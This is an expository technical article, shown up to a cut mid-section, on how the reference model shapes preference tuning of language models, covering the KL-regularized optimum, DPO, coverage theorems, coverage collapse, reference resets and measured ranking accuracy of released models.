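# Choosing or Improving the Reference Model Before Preference Tuning

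## What the reference model does in preference tuning

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training, meant to make the model more often produce responses that people, or automated graders standing in for them, judge to be better. Most methods penalize the model for moving away from a frozen earlier model, called the reference model. The penalty guards against several kinds of damage, but it can also keep a response rare after tuning if the reference model almost never produces it, however much the graders like it. How rare a response must be for this to happen depends on a few quantities that fit into one short formula.

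A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a complete response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, written π(y|x). Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

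First, pretraining adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of general text. The resulting base model can continue a text but has no particular habit of answering questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train it to imitate example responses. Next, they collect preference pairs, in which a grader compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Such judgments are often easier to collect than expert-written examples, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

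In the older way of using these pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r(x,y). They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a grader prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If a's reward is higher by 1, the grader picks a about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The developers then train the policy by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward, and this step uses the reference model.

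### The objective and its optimum

The training objective has two terms. For each prompt, the developers look for the policy π that maximizes

average reward of π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π favours responses to which π_ref assigns low probability. β sets the strength of the penalty. Training changes only the policy and leaves the reward model and the reference fixed.

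Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, which is the only text it scores accurately, and it preserves variety in the responses. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The paper lists translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation among the tasks where researchers have seen fine-tuned models degenerate in this way.

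With the penalty, the optimum has an exact form, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Fix a prompt and define a new distribution by reweighting the reference:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Put this expression for the reward into the objective. The reference cancels, and what remains is

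β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first part does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_opt. So π_opt is the unique maximizer, and it gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

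Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(reward/β) plays the part of the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. The correspondence is easiest to see with two responses a and b:

π_opt(a)/π_opt(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The optimum of preference tuning can be read as a Bayesian update, in which evidence multiplies the reference model's prior odds to give posterior odds. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a large β makes the evidence weak and the update modest. This is a useful way to think about a poor reference, since a prior that nearly rules something out needs very strong evidence to overturn it. However, it does not describe the course of training. Korbak and colleagues concede that it does not yet explain some regularities in RLHF experiments and gives little help with choosing settings.

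### Where the reference enters DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. It rests on the equation for the reward used in the derivation above. The term log Z(x) is awkward to compute, because it runs over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference log Z(x) drops out. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from a preference pair, with y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one:

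loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

During DPO training, the reference model contributes only two numbers per pair, the log-probabilities it assigns to the chosen and rejected responses. It generates no text. The implicit reward for a response is β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs where the rejected response still has the higher implicit reward.

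If training starts from the reference itself, both policy-to-reference probability ratios equal one at the first step, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every pair, however probable the reference makes either response. DPO scores only the change since then, so the loss on a pair can fall while the rejected response remains more probable than the chosen one. Suppose the reference makes a rejected response e^20 (about 485 million) times as probable as the chosen one, and β is 0.1. Training that shifts the log-ratio by 10 in favour of the chosen response lowers the loss to 0.31 and gives an implicit reward gap of 1, but the rejected response is still about 22,000 times as probable. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) notes this gap between ranking two responses correctly by implicit reward and ranking them correctly by probability.

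In theory, DPO and reward-based tuning share the same optimum. The theorem assumes that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, and reaching the optimum in practice also requires enough pairs to determine the reward. Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, usually with one preference judgment per pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so it doesn't indicate when the policy has moved far enough. The optimum DPO aims at therefore only loosely predicts where a given run ends.

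### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has one good response, with a reward 1 higher than every other response, and the reference gives the good one probability p. The formula multiplies the odds of the good response, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general equation that reduces to the same rule in this case. The multiplier is about 485 million at β = 0.05, about 22,000 at β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and about 7.4 at β = 0.5, which they used for summarization.

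| Reference probability of the good response | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.069 | 0.996 | above 0.999999 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.022 | 0.998 |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.4 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The β = 0.1 column illustrates the concern behind much of the research on reference models, which is that tuning may not make a response common if the reference model almost never gives it. A response that the reference model gives one time in a hundred becomes nearly certain after tuning. One that it gives one time in a million becomes more than 20,000 times as likely but still appears in only about 2% of samples. One that it gives one time in a trillion remains too rare for a user to notice.

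A small calculation shows why the switch is abrupt. Moving all the probability onto a response with reference probability p produces a KL divergence of ln(1/p), which is 4.6 for one in a hundred, 13.8 for one in a million and 27.6 for one in a trillion. At β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.46, 1.38 and 2.76, and only the first is below the maximum reward gain of 1. Halving β halves the penalties, which brings the second below 1 too. The break-even point lies near p = e^(−1/β), about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1, and a response at that point ends up with roughly half the probability. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) states that, in general, the optimum's KL divergence from the reference is at most the gain in average reward divided by β.

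The example is less alarming than it may seem because it assumes a reward gap of only 1, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that graders prefer the good response 73% of the time. If they prefer it 95% of the time, the gap is about 3. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so tripling the gap has the same effect as dividing β by three. At β = 0.1, the multiplier becomes e^30, which raises even the one-in-a-trillion response to a probability of about 0.91. Whether a reference probability is too low therefore depends on β and the strength of the preference.

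### Exact zeros and weaker penalties

If the reference model gives a response exactly zero probability, no reward and no positive β can raise that probability at the optimum, because zero times any multiplier is zero. The KL penalty also rules out raising it, since a policy that puts any probability where the reference has none incurs an infinite KL divergence, as Matrenok and colleagues note. This barrier depends on the direction of the divergence. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) contrasts it with the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), under which moving probability to such responses incurs only a finite penalty.

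Language models rarely assign a response a probability of exactly zero, since their standard output layer gives every token some probability. The practical problem is therefore very small probabilities, and the table suggests lowering β to address it. As β goes to zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference can produce, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory.

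The factor exp(reward/β) amplifies mistakes in the reward as well as real differences in quality. Suppose that, on some prompt, good responses have a total reference probability of 1% and a true reward of 1. Flawed responses, perhaps long, confident and wrong, have a total reference probability of 0.01%, but the reward model overrates them at 1.2. The reference produces one flawed response for every hundred good ones. With the same reward error of 0.2 throughout, the optimum has about 7 flawed responses per hundred good ones at β = 0.1 and about 55 at β = 0.05. At β = 0.02, flawed responses outnumber good ones by 220 to 1.

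A small β carries a further risk, even when the reward is accurate. The derivation assumes the policy can be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning (2026)* argues that when the network cannot represent the ideal optimum and β is small, training tends towards a policy that repeats a few valid responses. This prediction is theoretical and qualitative, but it matches the kind of collapse that the penalty is meant to prevent.

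Liu, Liu and Cohan used DPO to tune two 7-billion-parameter models on the same preference data, with values of β from 0.1 down to 0.005. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. The model built on Mistral 7B scored 7.6 before tuning, 14.0 at β = 0.1, 16.3 at β = 0.01 and 12.4 at β = 0.005. The Tulu 2 model rose from 8.5 to a best score of 10.5 at β = 0.02, but fell below its starting score to 7.9 at β = 0.01, and its output degenerated at β = 0.005. Lowering β to loosen the constraint to the reference model helped both models up to a point, but the safe range was narrow and differed between them. The scores don't show whether reward errors or unstable training caused the declines. Liu and colleagues suspect unstable training, because they found that a small β pushes the probabilities of certain tokens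 to extremes.

Developers can also limit the distance by stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with ending training once the policy reaches a set KL distance. A run that stops early usually falls short of the optimum in the table.

### One text or all good responses

The worked example has a single good response, but real prompts almost always have many. Any particular long response is improbable, even under a model that answers very well. For example, a 200-token response in which each token has probability 0.9 given the preceding text is very predictable, yet its probability is 0.9^200, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A tiny probability for one reference answer in a dataset is therefore not evidence of a poor reference model.

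The total probability of all good responses is what counts. If ten million different good answers each have probability 10⁻⁹, the model gives a good answer 1% of the time. When every good response has reward 1 and every other response has reward 0, the formula multiplies the probability of each good response by the same factor, so the totals follow the same odds rule as before. Matrenok and colleagues use this total, which they call the success probability. The first column of the table can then stand for the whole set of good responses, whose relative proportions stay the same as in the reference model. Coverage is the general term for how much probability a model gives to good responses, and theorists have defined it precisely in several ways that do not all agree.

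DPO trains on particular responses, and each preference pair raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Because the network uses the same weights for every text, an update on one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. This can spread improvement or damage far beyond the responses in the data. The formula for the optimum doesn't describe this effect, because it treats each response as a separate entry in a list.

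The total probability also decides whether training ever meets a good response. If a policy produces one with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in N independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample from the reference model has probability p of being a correct response, the chance of getting at least one in N independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1%, about 299 samples give a 95% chance. When p is one in a million, the same chance takes about 3 million samples, and when p is one in a trillion, about 3 trillion. With k in place of N, this formula gives pass@k, which researchers use to measure what a model can do in repeated attempts.

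In reward-based tuning on on-policy data (responses sampled from the model in training), a low probability p of a good response under the reference model can limit learning more than the KL penalty does. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives a good response a probability of 0.998 even if its probability under the reference model was one in a million. But a training run that draws eight samples for that prompt has only about a 1 in 125,000 chance of finding a good response, and if all eight score zero, the rewards don't favour good responses over bad ones. Lowering β does not help, because it has no effect on the first samples. Progress on easier prompts may raise p through the shared weights. DPO on responses from people or stronger models avoids the search because the data already contains good responses, though the policy may not learn to produce such responses itself.

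### Starting model and reference

The same model is usually both the starting point for training and the reference against which the penalty or the DPO loss measures movement. Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model for both. Where no suitable SFT model existed, they made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In their standard recipe, the SFT model also generates the responses that the graders compare, so a weak SFT model can hurt the preference data too.

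The mathematics doesn't require the starting model and the reference model to be the same. The reference appears in the objective, the optimum and the loss, but the starting model doesn't. If training always reached the exact optimum, the choice of starting weights would make no difference. In practice, training makes a limited number of updates to the network's weights, so the starting model matters a great deal. It determines which responses the first samples contain and how far the weights have to move.

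A developer can therefore keep the SFT model as the starting point and use another model as the reference, as Liu, Liu and Cohan did in part of their study. The DPO loss then no longer starts at log 2 on every pair, because the two models already assign different probabilities to the responses before the first update. Most experiments change the starting model and the reference together, so when a better SFT model leads to a better result after DPO, the gain may come from the new reference, the new starting weights or both. Separating these effects requires a run that changes one and holds the other fixed.

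## Theorems on how much probability good responses need

The formula for the optimum describes the policy that perfect training would reach, but not how many preference judgments, samples from the model or training steps it takes to get there. Theorists have worked out these requirements, and their results all depend on coverage. A theorem about one definition of coverage rarely carries over to another.

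### Two measures of coverage

The coverage coefficient compares the reference with the optimal policy. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, take the ratio of the two models' probabilities for every prompt and response, and keep the largest:

coverage coefficient = max over x and y of π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

A coefficient of 100 means that the optimal policy makes some response 100 times as likely as the reference does. The coefficient is also roughly the number of samples a developer must draw from the reference to get a high reward by chance.

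Response coverage leaves the optimal policy out. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, add up the probability that a model gives to all the highest-reward responses to a prompt, take one over that total, and average over prompts:

response coverage = average over x of 1 / π(highest-reward responses | x)

For a single prompt, response coverage is the expected number of samples needed to get one of the best responses, so a high value is bad despite the name.

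In the earlier worked example, where one good response has a reward 1 higher than every other response, the two measures have the following values.

| Reference probability of the good response | Response coverage | Coverage coefficient at β = 0.1 | Coverage coefficient at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 21,600 | 998,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 22,000 | 485 million |

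The coverage coefficient levels off because, unlike response coverage, it has a ceiling of exp(maximum reward/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At that β, a one-in-a-million response and a one-in-a-trillion response have almost the same coefficient, although the optimal policy gives the first in about 2% of samples and the second practically never. A moderate coefficient can therefore mean either that the reference is good or that the penalty is so strong that the optimum barely differs from a bad reference.

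Response coverage averages the reciprocal of the model's probability of giving a best response, so the hardest prompts dominate it. If a model gives a best response half the time on one prompt and one time in a thousand on another, its response coverage over the two is 501, although a random sample is a best response about 25% of the time. If the probability is zero on even one prompt, response coverage is infinite. It also counts only responses with exactly the highest reward, which suits mathematics problems with right and wrong answers better than chat, where a response just short of the best is usually fine.

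Neither measure gets worse just because a model has many ways to answer well. In the earlier case of ten million good answers with a total probability of 1%, response coverage is 100 and the coverage coefficient at β = 0.1 is very nearly 100. Some theorists use a finer measure, the coverage profile, which gives how often the probability ratio exceeds each threshold.

### What preference pairs leave undetermined

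DPO on a fixed dataset learns only from the responses in its pairs. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can therefore fit the pairs very well and still return a policy that does arbitrarily badly on the objective DPO is meant to maximize.

The construction has one prompt and three responses. The reference splits its probability between y₁ and y₂ and gives y₃ none. The preference pairs consist of samples from the reference, so y₃ never appears in them. For simplicity, suppose the normalizing constant Z is 1. The optimal policy then gives y₁ and y₂ probabilities of π_ref · exp(r/β), which add up to one.

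If a policy's implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both too low by a small amount e, its probabilities for them are the optimal ones multiplied by exp(−e/β). They therefore add up to less than one, and the remainder goes to y₃. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 puts 9.5% of the probability on y₃, and an error of 0.1 puts 63% there.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, and both have shifted by the same amount, so the loss is the same as at the optimum. Song and colleagues assume a stronger condition than the loss enforces. They require the implicit rewards themselves, not only their differences, to be accurate on average over the reference model's responses, and the bad policy still meets this requirement.

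"Arbitrarily bad" here means that the objective equals minus infinity. This comes entirely from the KL penalty, since the reward is bounded. The response y₃ could even be decent, but the data don't determine how much probability it gets. The proposition also shows only that some bad policy fits the data. It doesn't show whether gradient descent from the reference would reach that policy.

The result depends less on the exact zero than it seems to. If the reference gave y₃ a probability of one in a trillion, a policy that gives it 9.5% would incur a penalty of about 0.24 on that response instead of an infinite one. But a dataset of ordinary size would still contain no pair with y₃, so the loss would still not reflect the problem.

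Song and colleagues also prove a guarantee for DPO under a condition they call global coverage, which requires that no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference does, for some constant C. DPO's shortfall from the optimum is then at most of the order of C times the root-mean-square error in the implicit rewards. But if a policy can be any distribution, C must be at least the number of possible responses, because one allowed policy always gives the response that is least likely under the reference. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 200 tokens, that number is about 10^940, so the guarantee holds but is too loose to be useful.

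DPO often works well in practice, so something outside this theorem must constrain it, and shared weights are the obvious candidate. Song and colleagues give an example in which responses share features and the policy is linear in those features. DPO can then correctly raise the probability of a best response that appears in no pair, while lowering the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses in the pairs. Without shared features, DPO can also raise the probability of bad responses that appear in no pair.

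### Why sampling during training helps

Reward-based tuning can avoid the three-response problem even when it starts from the same preference pairs, because it measures the KL divergence on samples from the policy being trained. A policy with 9.5% of its probability on y₃ produces y₃ about once in ten samples, so the KL penalty accounts for it.

Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the tuned policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. The reference then only has to cover policies within that distance. This condition, which they call local coverage, can be much weaker than covering every policy.

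The weaker condition can still be hard to meet. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the permitted distance is 20. This allows a policy that always gives one response, even if the reference gives that response a probability of only about two in a billion. The ratio of the two probabilities is then nearly 500 million, and the error bound grows in proportion to the largest such ratio.

The contrast with DPO also depends on the reward model being bounded. Song and colleagues concede that reward-based tuning would also fail if the reward model could give y₃ an unlimited score. They consider the bound realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

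They tested the idea with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty estimated on fresh samples from the policy, which need no preference labels. On a summarization task with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO had a GPT-4-judged win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence from the reference model of 49, compared with 69. For chat, they trained only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

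These gains fit the theory and take less compute than full reinforcement learning, which still had the higher win rate on summarization. But they are weak evidence about coverage, because less drift from the reference could help for several reasons, and neither experiment varied how well the reference covered good responses.

### How many samples a search needs

The guarantee for reward-based tuning assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for its reward model. Finding that policy is the hard part when the reference is poor. Foster and colleagues count how many samples and how many reward labels a learner needs to find a good response. The learner can sample responses from the reference or from tuned versions of it, and can get reward labels from a source such as a human grader or a program that checks proofs.

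Their lower bound, in its informal version, is

number of samples ≳ min{coverage coefficient, exp(maximum reward/β)}

where ≳ means "at least of the order of". The second term is just the ceiling on the coverage coefficient, so the bound says that a learner needs about as many samples as the coefficient, unless it labels a large share of all possible responses.

The proof uses a problem in which only one of very many responses has a high reward. The reference rarely produces that response, and neither does a tuned policy unless its parameters point almost exactly towards it. The theorem shows that the learner can do no better than to try one parameter setting after another, which takes exponentially many attempts as the number of parameters grows, or to keep sampling from the reference until the response turns up.

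The exact theorem is milder than the informal bound at the settings developers use. For a maximum reward of 1 and d features, a learner that labels fewer than an eighth of all responses needs samples of the order of

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}

where C is the largest coverage coefficient the problem allows. The exponent 1/(2β) is half of what the informal version has. At β = 0.1 and with 1,000 features, the first two terms are both about 148, a long way from 22,000. At β = 0.05 and with 8,000 features, they reach 22,000. The theorem is informative about how fast the cost grows as β shrinks, and much less so about the cost of a particular run.

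It also concerns a very simple kind of model, the linear softmax policy. Training adjusts only the weights on fixed features of each response, much like training the last layer of a network and freezing the rest. The learner sees a response's features only after sampling it. The instance is a worst case with a single prompt, and nothing in it guides the learner toward the hidden response. In real training, easier prompts and partly correct answers may provide that guidance.

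Foster and colleagues show one way to reduce the computation needed. If the optimal policy can generate its responses token by token, and the learner can restart generation from partial responses, then what matters is the reference's coverage of single tokens or short steps, which can be far better than its coverage of whole responses. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the reference makes the right move one time in ten at each step, while the optimal policy always makes it. The optimal policy is ten billion times as likely as the reference to produce the whole solution, but only ten times as likely to make the right move at a given step. The learner then needs some way to tell which partial responses are promising.

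The lower bound assumes that the learner has to find the missing response by sampling, so it also doesn't apply to a developer who gets that response from an expert or a stronger model. This exception is the main theoretical argument for fine-tuning a weak model on good responses before preference tuning.

### Saving labels without saving computation

A developer with a poor reference does not necessarily need many reward labels. The main example is XPO, a method Xie and colleagues introduced in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024). Ordinary online DPO repeatedly samples pairs from the current policy, has them labelled, and retrains on all the labels so far. It samples a rare good response only by chance, so in the worst case the number of labels it needs is about equal to the coverage coefficient. XPO adds a bonus to the loss that steers the policy towards responses it has not yet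 tried. According to Foster and colleagues' summary of the result for linear softmax policies, XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² labels whatever the reference's coverage, where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted shortfall.

The retraining step is difficult because the theorem assumes that each round finds the policy that minimizes the loss. The bonus makes that loss non-convex, so gradient descent may stop at a policy that doesn't minimize it. No known method is guaranteed to find the minimum in a reasonable time, even for linear softmax policies. Foster and colleagues also state a theorem that no method that explores only by sampling from linear softmax policies can both use few labels and run in polynomial time.

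Developers can still run XPO and hope gradient descent does well enough. Xie and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, in an evaluation they call preliminary. XPO beat the same procedure without the bonus on chat benchmarks and performed about as well as a model trained with four times as much data. The starting model was already a competent chat model, so the test gives little evidence about how XPO works with references that almost never produce good responses.

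The distinction between labels and computation matters in practice. Suppose a good response turns up once in a million samples. Generating a million responses is expensive but possible for a few important prompts, but paying people to judge them all is not feasible. A learner that can detect which samples are unlike anything already labelled could have people judge only those.

Foster and colleagues built their method, SpannerSampling, on this idea. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference, but collects reward labels only when the difference between the two responses' features points in a direction that earlier pairs did not cover. The number of labels therefore stays limited however many samples it draws. The number of samples grows with the coverage coefficient, as the lower bound requires. The final policy also works by filtering samples from the reference, and the number it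 needs for each response it returns is on the order of the coverage coefficient.

For checkable tasks such as mathematics, labels are very easy to obtain, so needing fewer of them matters less. Computation is then the limiting factor, and the only ways around a poor reference model in these theorems are a structured search or outside examples.

### How training can lose good responses

Huang and colleagues prove that even if the reference model gives the best response a high probability, training it towards higher reward can make that response very unlikely. They call this coverage collapse.

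The theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning method that the widely used PPO and GRPO build on. REINFORCE samples responses and raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward. The theorem assumes exact gradients, as if every update averaged over infinitely many samples, so unlucky samples have no effect. It also assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable score for each response, so similar responses don't interfere with each other.

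A small example shows how reward can rise while the best response declines. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.2, a slightly worse one has reward 0.9 and probability 0.6, and a hundred bad responses with reward 0 share the remaining 0.2. The average reward is 0.74. REINFORCE changes each response's score by the step size times

probability × (reward − average reward)

That comes to 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best response and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the slightly worse one. The slightly worse response gains more because it started with more probability. If training continues in small steps, the best response's probability falls to about 0.12 while the average reward rises to 0.88. The best response starts to recover only when the total probability of the bad responses is down to about 3%.

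In this example the loss is mild and temporary, but Huang and colleagues construct instances where it is extreme. The starting model, which is also the reference, has a response coverage of at most 6, so it gives the best response at least one time in six. Seventeen samples would include that response with 95% probability. But before REINFORCE comes within ε of the maximum reward and stays there, response coverage rises to exp(c/√ε) for some constant c, and the number of training steps grows at least in proportion to this value. If c were 1, coverage would reach about 22,000 at ε = 0.01 and about 10^43 at ε = 0.0001. Expected reward increases throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward curve would see a long plateau but not its cause.

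The theorem holds for every strength β of the KL penalty, even though the penalty holds the policy near a reference that gives the best response so often. For the policy to come within ε of the maximum reward, β must be of the order of ε or smaller, and a penalty that weak starts to push the best response's probability back up only after most of it is gone. A strong penalty would preserve the best response but keep the policy from getting that close to the maximum.

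That argument applies to a developer who wants nearly the maximum reward. The theorem does not show that a run collapses when the developer tunes at β = 0.1 and is content with the optimum for that β. The theorem also concerns specially built instances. Huang and colleagues expect the same problem in real networks because their instances are so simple, but that is a conjecture. Shared weights might spread the damage or repair it.

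### Why resetting the reference helps

The proposed remedy is to train in rounds. At the start of each round, the developer replaces the reference with the latest policy, then trains with a strong penalty for moving away from it. Some developers already update the reference this way during long training runs.

The formula for the optimum shows why small moves add up. A round at β = 1 multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward), before normalization, and the next round multiplies the result by exp(reward) again. Ten rounds multiply by exp(10 × reward), the same factor as at the optimum of a single run at β = 0.1. But no single round has to move far, and if each one reaches its optimum exactly, the probability of the best responses never falls.

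In that ideal case, Huang and colleagues show that the shortfall in reward after t rounds is at most

β · ln(response coverage of the starting model) / t

With β = 1, bringing the shortfall below 0.1 takes 18 rounds when the response coverage is 6 and about 140 when it is one million. A very poor starting model therefore appears to need only about eight times as many rounds as a good one.

Real training only approximates each round's optimum, so a good starting model is again an advantage. The less probability the starting model gives to a best response, the more accurately each round must be solved to keep errors from overwhelming that probability. For linear softmax policies and a simplified version of PPO, the bound on the number of samples and training steps grows in proportion to response coverage divided by ε³. Raising response coverage from 6 to one million multiplies that bound by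 about 170,000. Resets preserve the starting model's coverage but don't improve it.

The theorem only partly guarantees that coverage is kept. On most prompts (at least 79% with 100 rounds), every intermediate policy gives the best responses at least half as often as the starting model did. The proof also treats each response as a single unit, although Huang and colleagues acknowledge that probability ratios between policies can become very large over a long sequence of tokens.

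### How coverage can improve during training

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion about a batched form of on-policy DPO that keeps the original reference throughout. Each round samples pairs from the current policy, obtains preference labels, and minimizes the usual DPO loss. If the batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the optimum, so its samples are more informative and the next round gets closer still.

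Coverage here is measured through the features of responses, and lower values are better. It is low when samples from the current policy vary in all the directions in which the optimal policy's responses vary. The number of pairs in the first batch must be about as large as the highest coverage value within a radius R, the largest distance between parameters that the problem allows. After that, the distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor each round.

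A learner that has only pairs from the original reference needs at least on the order of coverage/ε² pairs to bring the parameters within ε of the optimal ones. With a coverage of one million, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is ten billion pairs, ignoring constants, whereas on-policy DPO needs about seven rounds of a million pairs each. Both learners need the first million, so a poor reference still requires many pairs at the start, even with on-policy sampling. If another model wrote the responses in the dataset, the lower bound depends on that model's coverage instead of the reference's, so a developer can improve the data without changing the reference.

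The theorem assumes that the policies are linear softmax policies, that they can represent the reward exactly, that graders follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that training reaches the true minimum of the loss in every round. The last assumption is realistic for linear policies because their DPO loss is convex, but training a full network is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

Kim and colleagues also describe a sampling scheme that does not depend on coverage and finishes in two rounds. It mixes the policy's own samples with responses chosen in advance to vary as widely as possible. Choosing those responses requires the features of every possible response to every prompt. The learner in Foster and colleagues' lower bound does not have these features, and no developer could list them for a language model.

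This result is mostly compatible with the warning from Huang and colleagues that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to coverage collapse because it has the same optimum as their fixed-reference objective. They prove the collapse for REINFORCE, not for DPO, but DPO may still need very large batches. Under a fixed reference, getting close to the maximum reward requires a small β, which puts the optimal policy far from the reference and makes R large, and the batch that on-policy DPO needs can grow as fast as e^(2R). A developer who aims for nearly the maximum reward may therefore need exponentially many training steps with REINFORCE or exponentially many preference pairs with DPO.

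Kim and colleagues argue against resetting the reference to the previous round's policy, because the multiplications never stop. After enough rounds, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response and no longer reflects how strongly graders prefer one response to another. Huang and colleagues consider this outcome a success because their goal is the highest expected reward.

Stopping after a fixed number of rounds would partly satisfy both. Ten exact rounds at β = 1 produce the same policy as one exact run at β = 0.1, with the same variety of responses, and each step is easier. Continuing to 50 rounds is equivalent to one run at β = 0.02. In the earlier example with an overrated reward, flawed responses outnumbered good ones by 220 to 1 at that setting. Neither analysis covers such reward errors, because both assume that the rewards or preference labels come from the true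 reward.

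## Measurements of preference rankings and repeated samples

The theorems take the reference model's probability of a good response as given, but a developer has to measure it. One method is to compute the probability that the model gives to each response in a dataset of preference pairs. Another is to sample many responses from the model and grade them. Computing probabilities takes one pass of each text through the model and needs no new labels. Sampling takes far more compute and needs a grader, but it measures what the model actually writes.

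The two methods can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose graders find one in five of a reference model's own responses to a prompt as good as the chosen response in the dataset, which a larger model wrote. The chosen response has 250 tokens, and the reference gives them a geometric mean probability of 0.4. The rejected response has 150 tokens with a geometric mean of 0.5. The reference then gives the rejected response about e^125 times the probability of the chosen one, although it writes a good answer 20% of the time. The wrong ranking comes only from the chosen response's length and unfamiliar wording. Conversely, a model may rank every pair correctly and still give nearly all its probability to bad responses that appear in no pair.

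### Ranking accuracy of released models

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the chosen response the higher probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured it for more than a dozen openly available models on six preference datasets, with 1,000 examples from each. Most of the preference-tuned models scored below 60%, where guessing on a pair gives 50%. Some of their results:

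| Model | Anthropic HH-RLHF | AlpacaFarm | Synthetic Instruct GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (base) | 46.0% | 40.2% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 46.3% | 42.1% | 77.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (preference-tuned) | 46.2% | 40.2% | 75.4% |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | 46.2% | 41.5% | 78.9% |
| Zephyr 7B (after DPO) | 46.5% | 42.1% | 79.6% |

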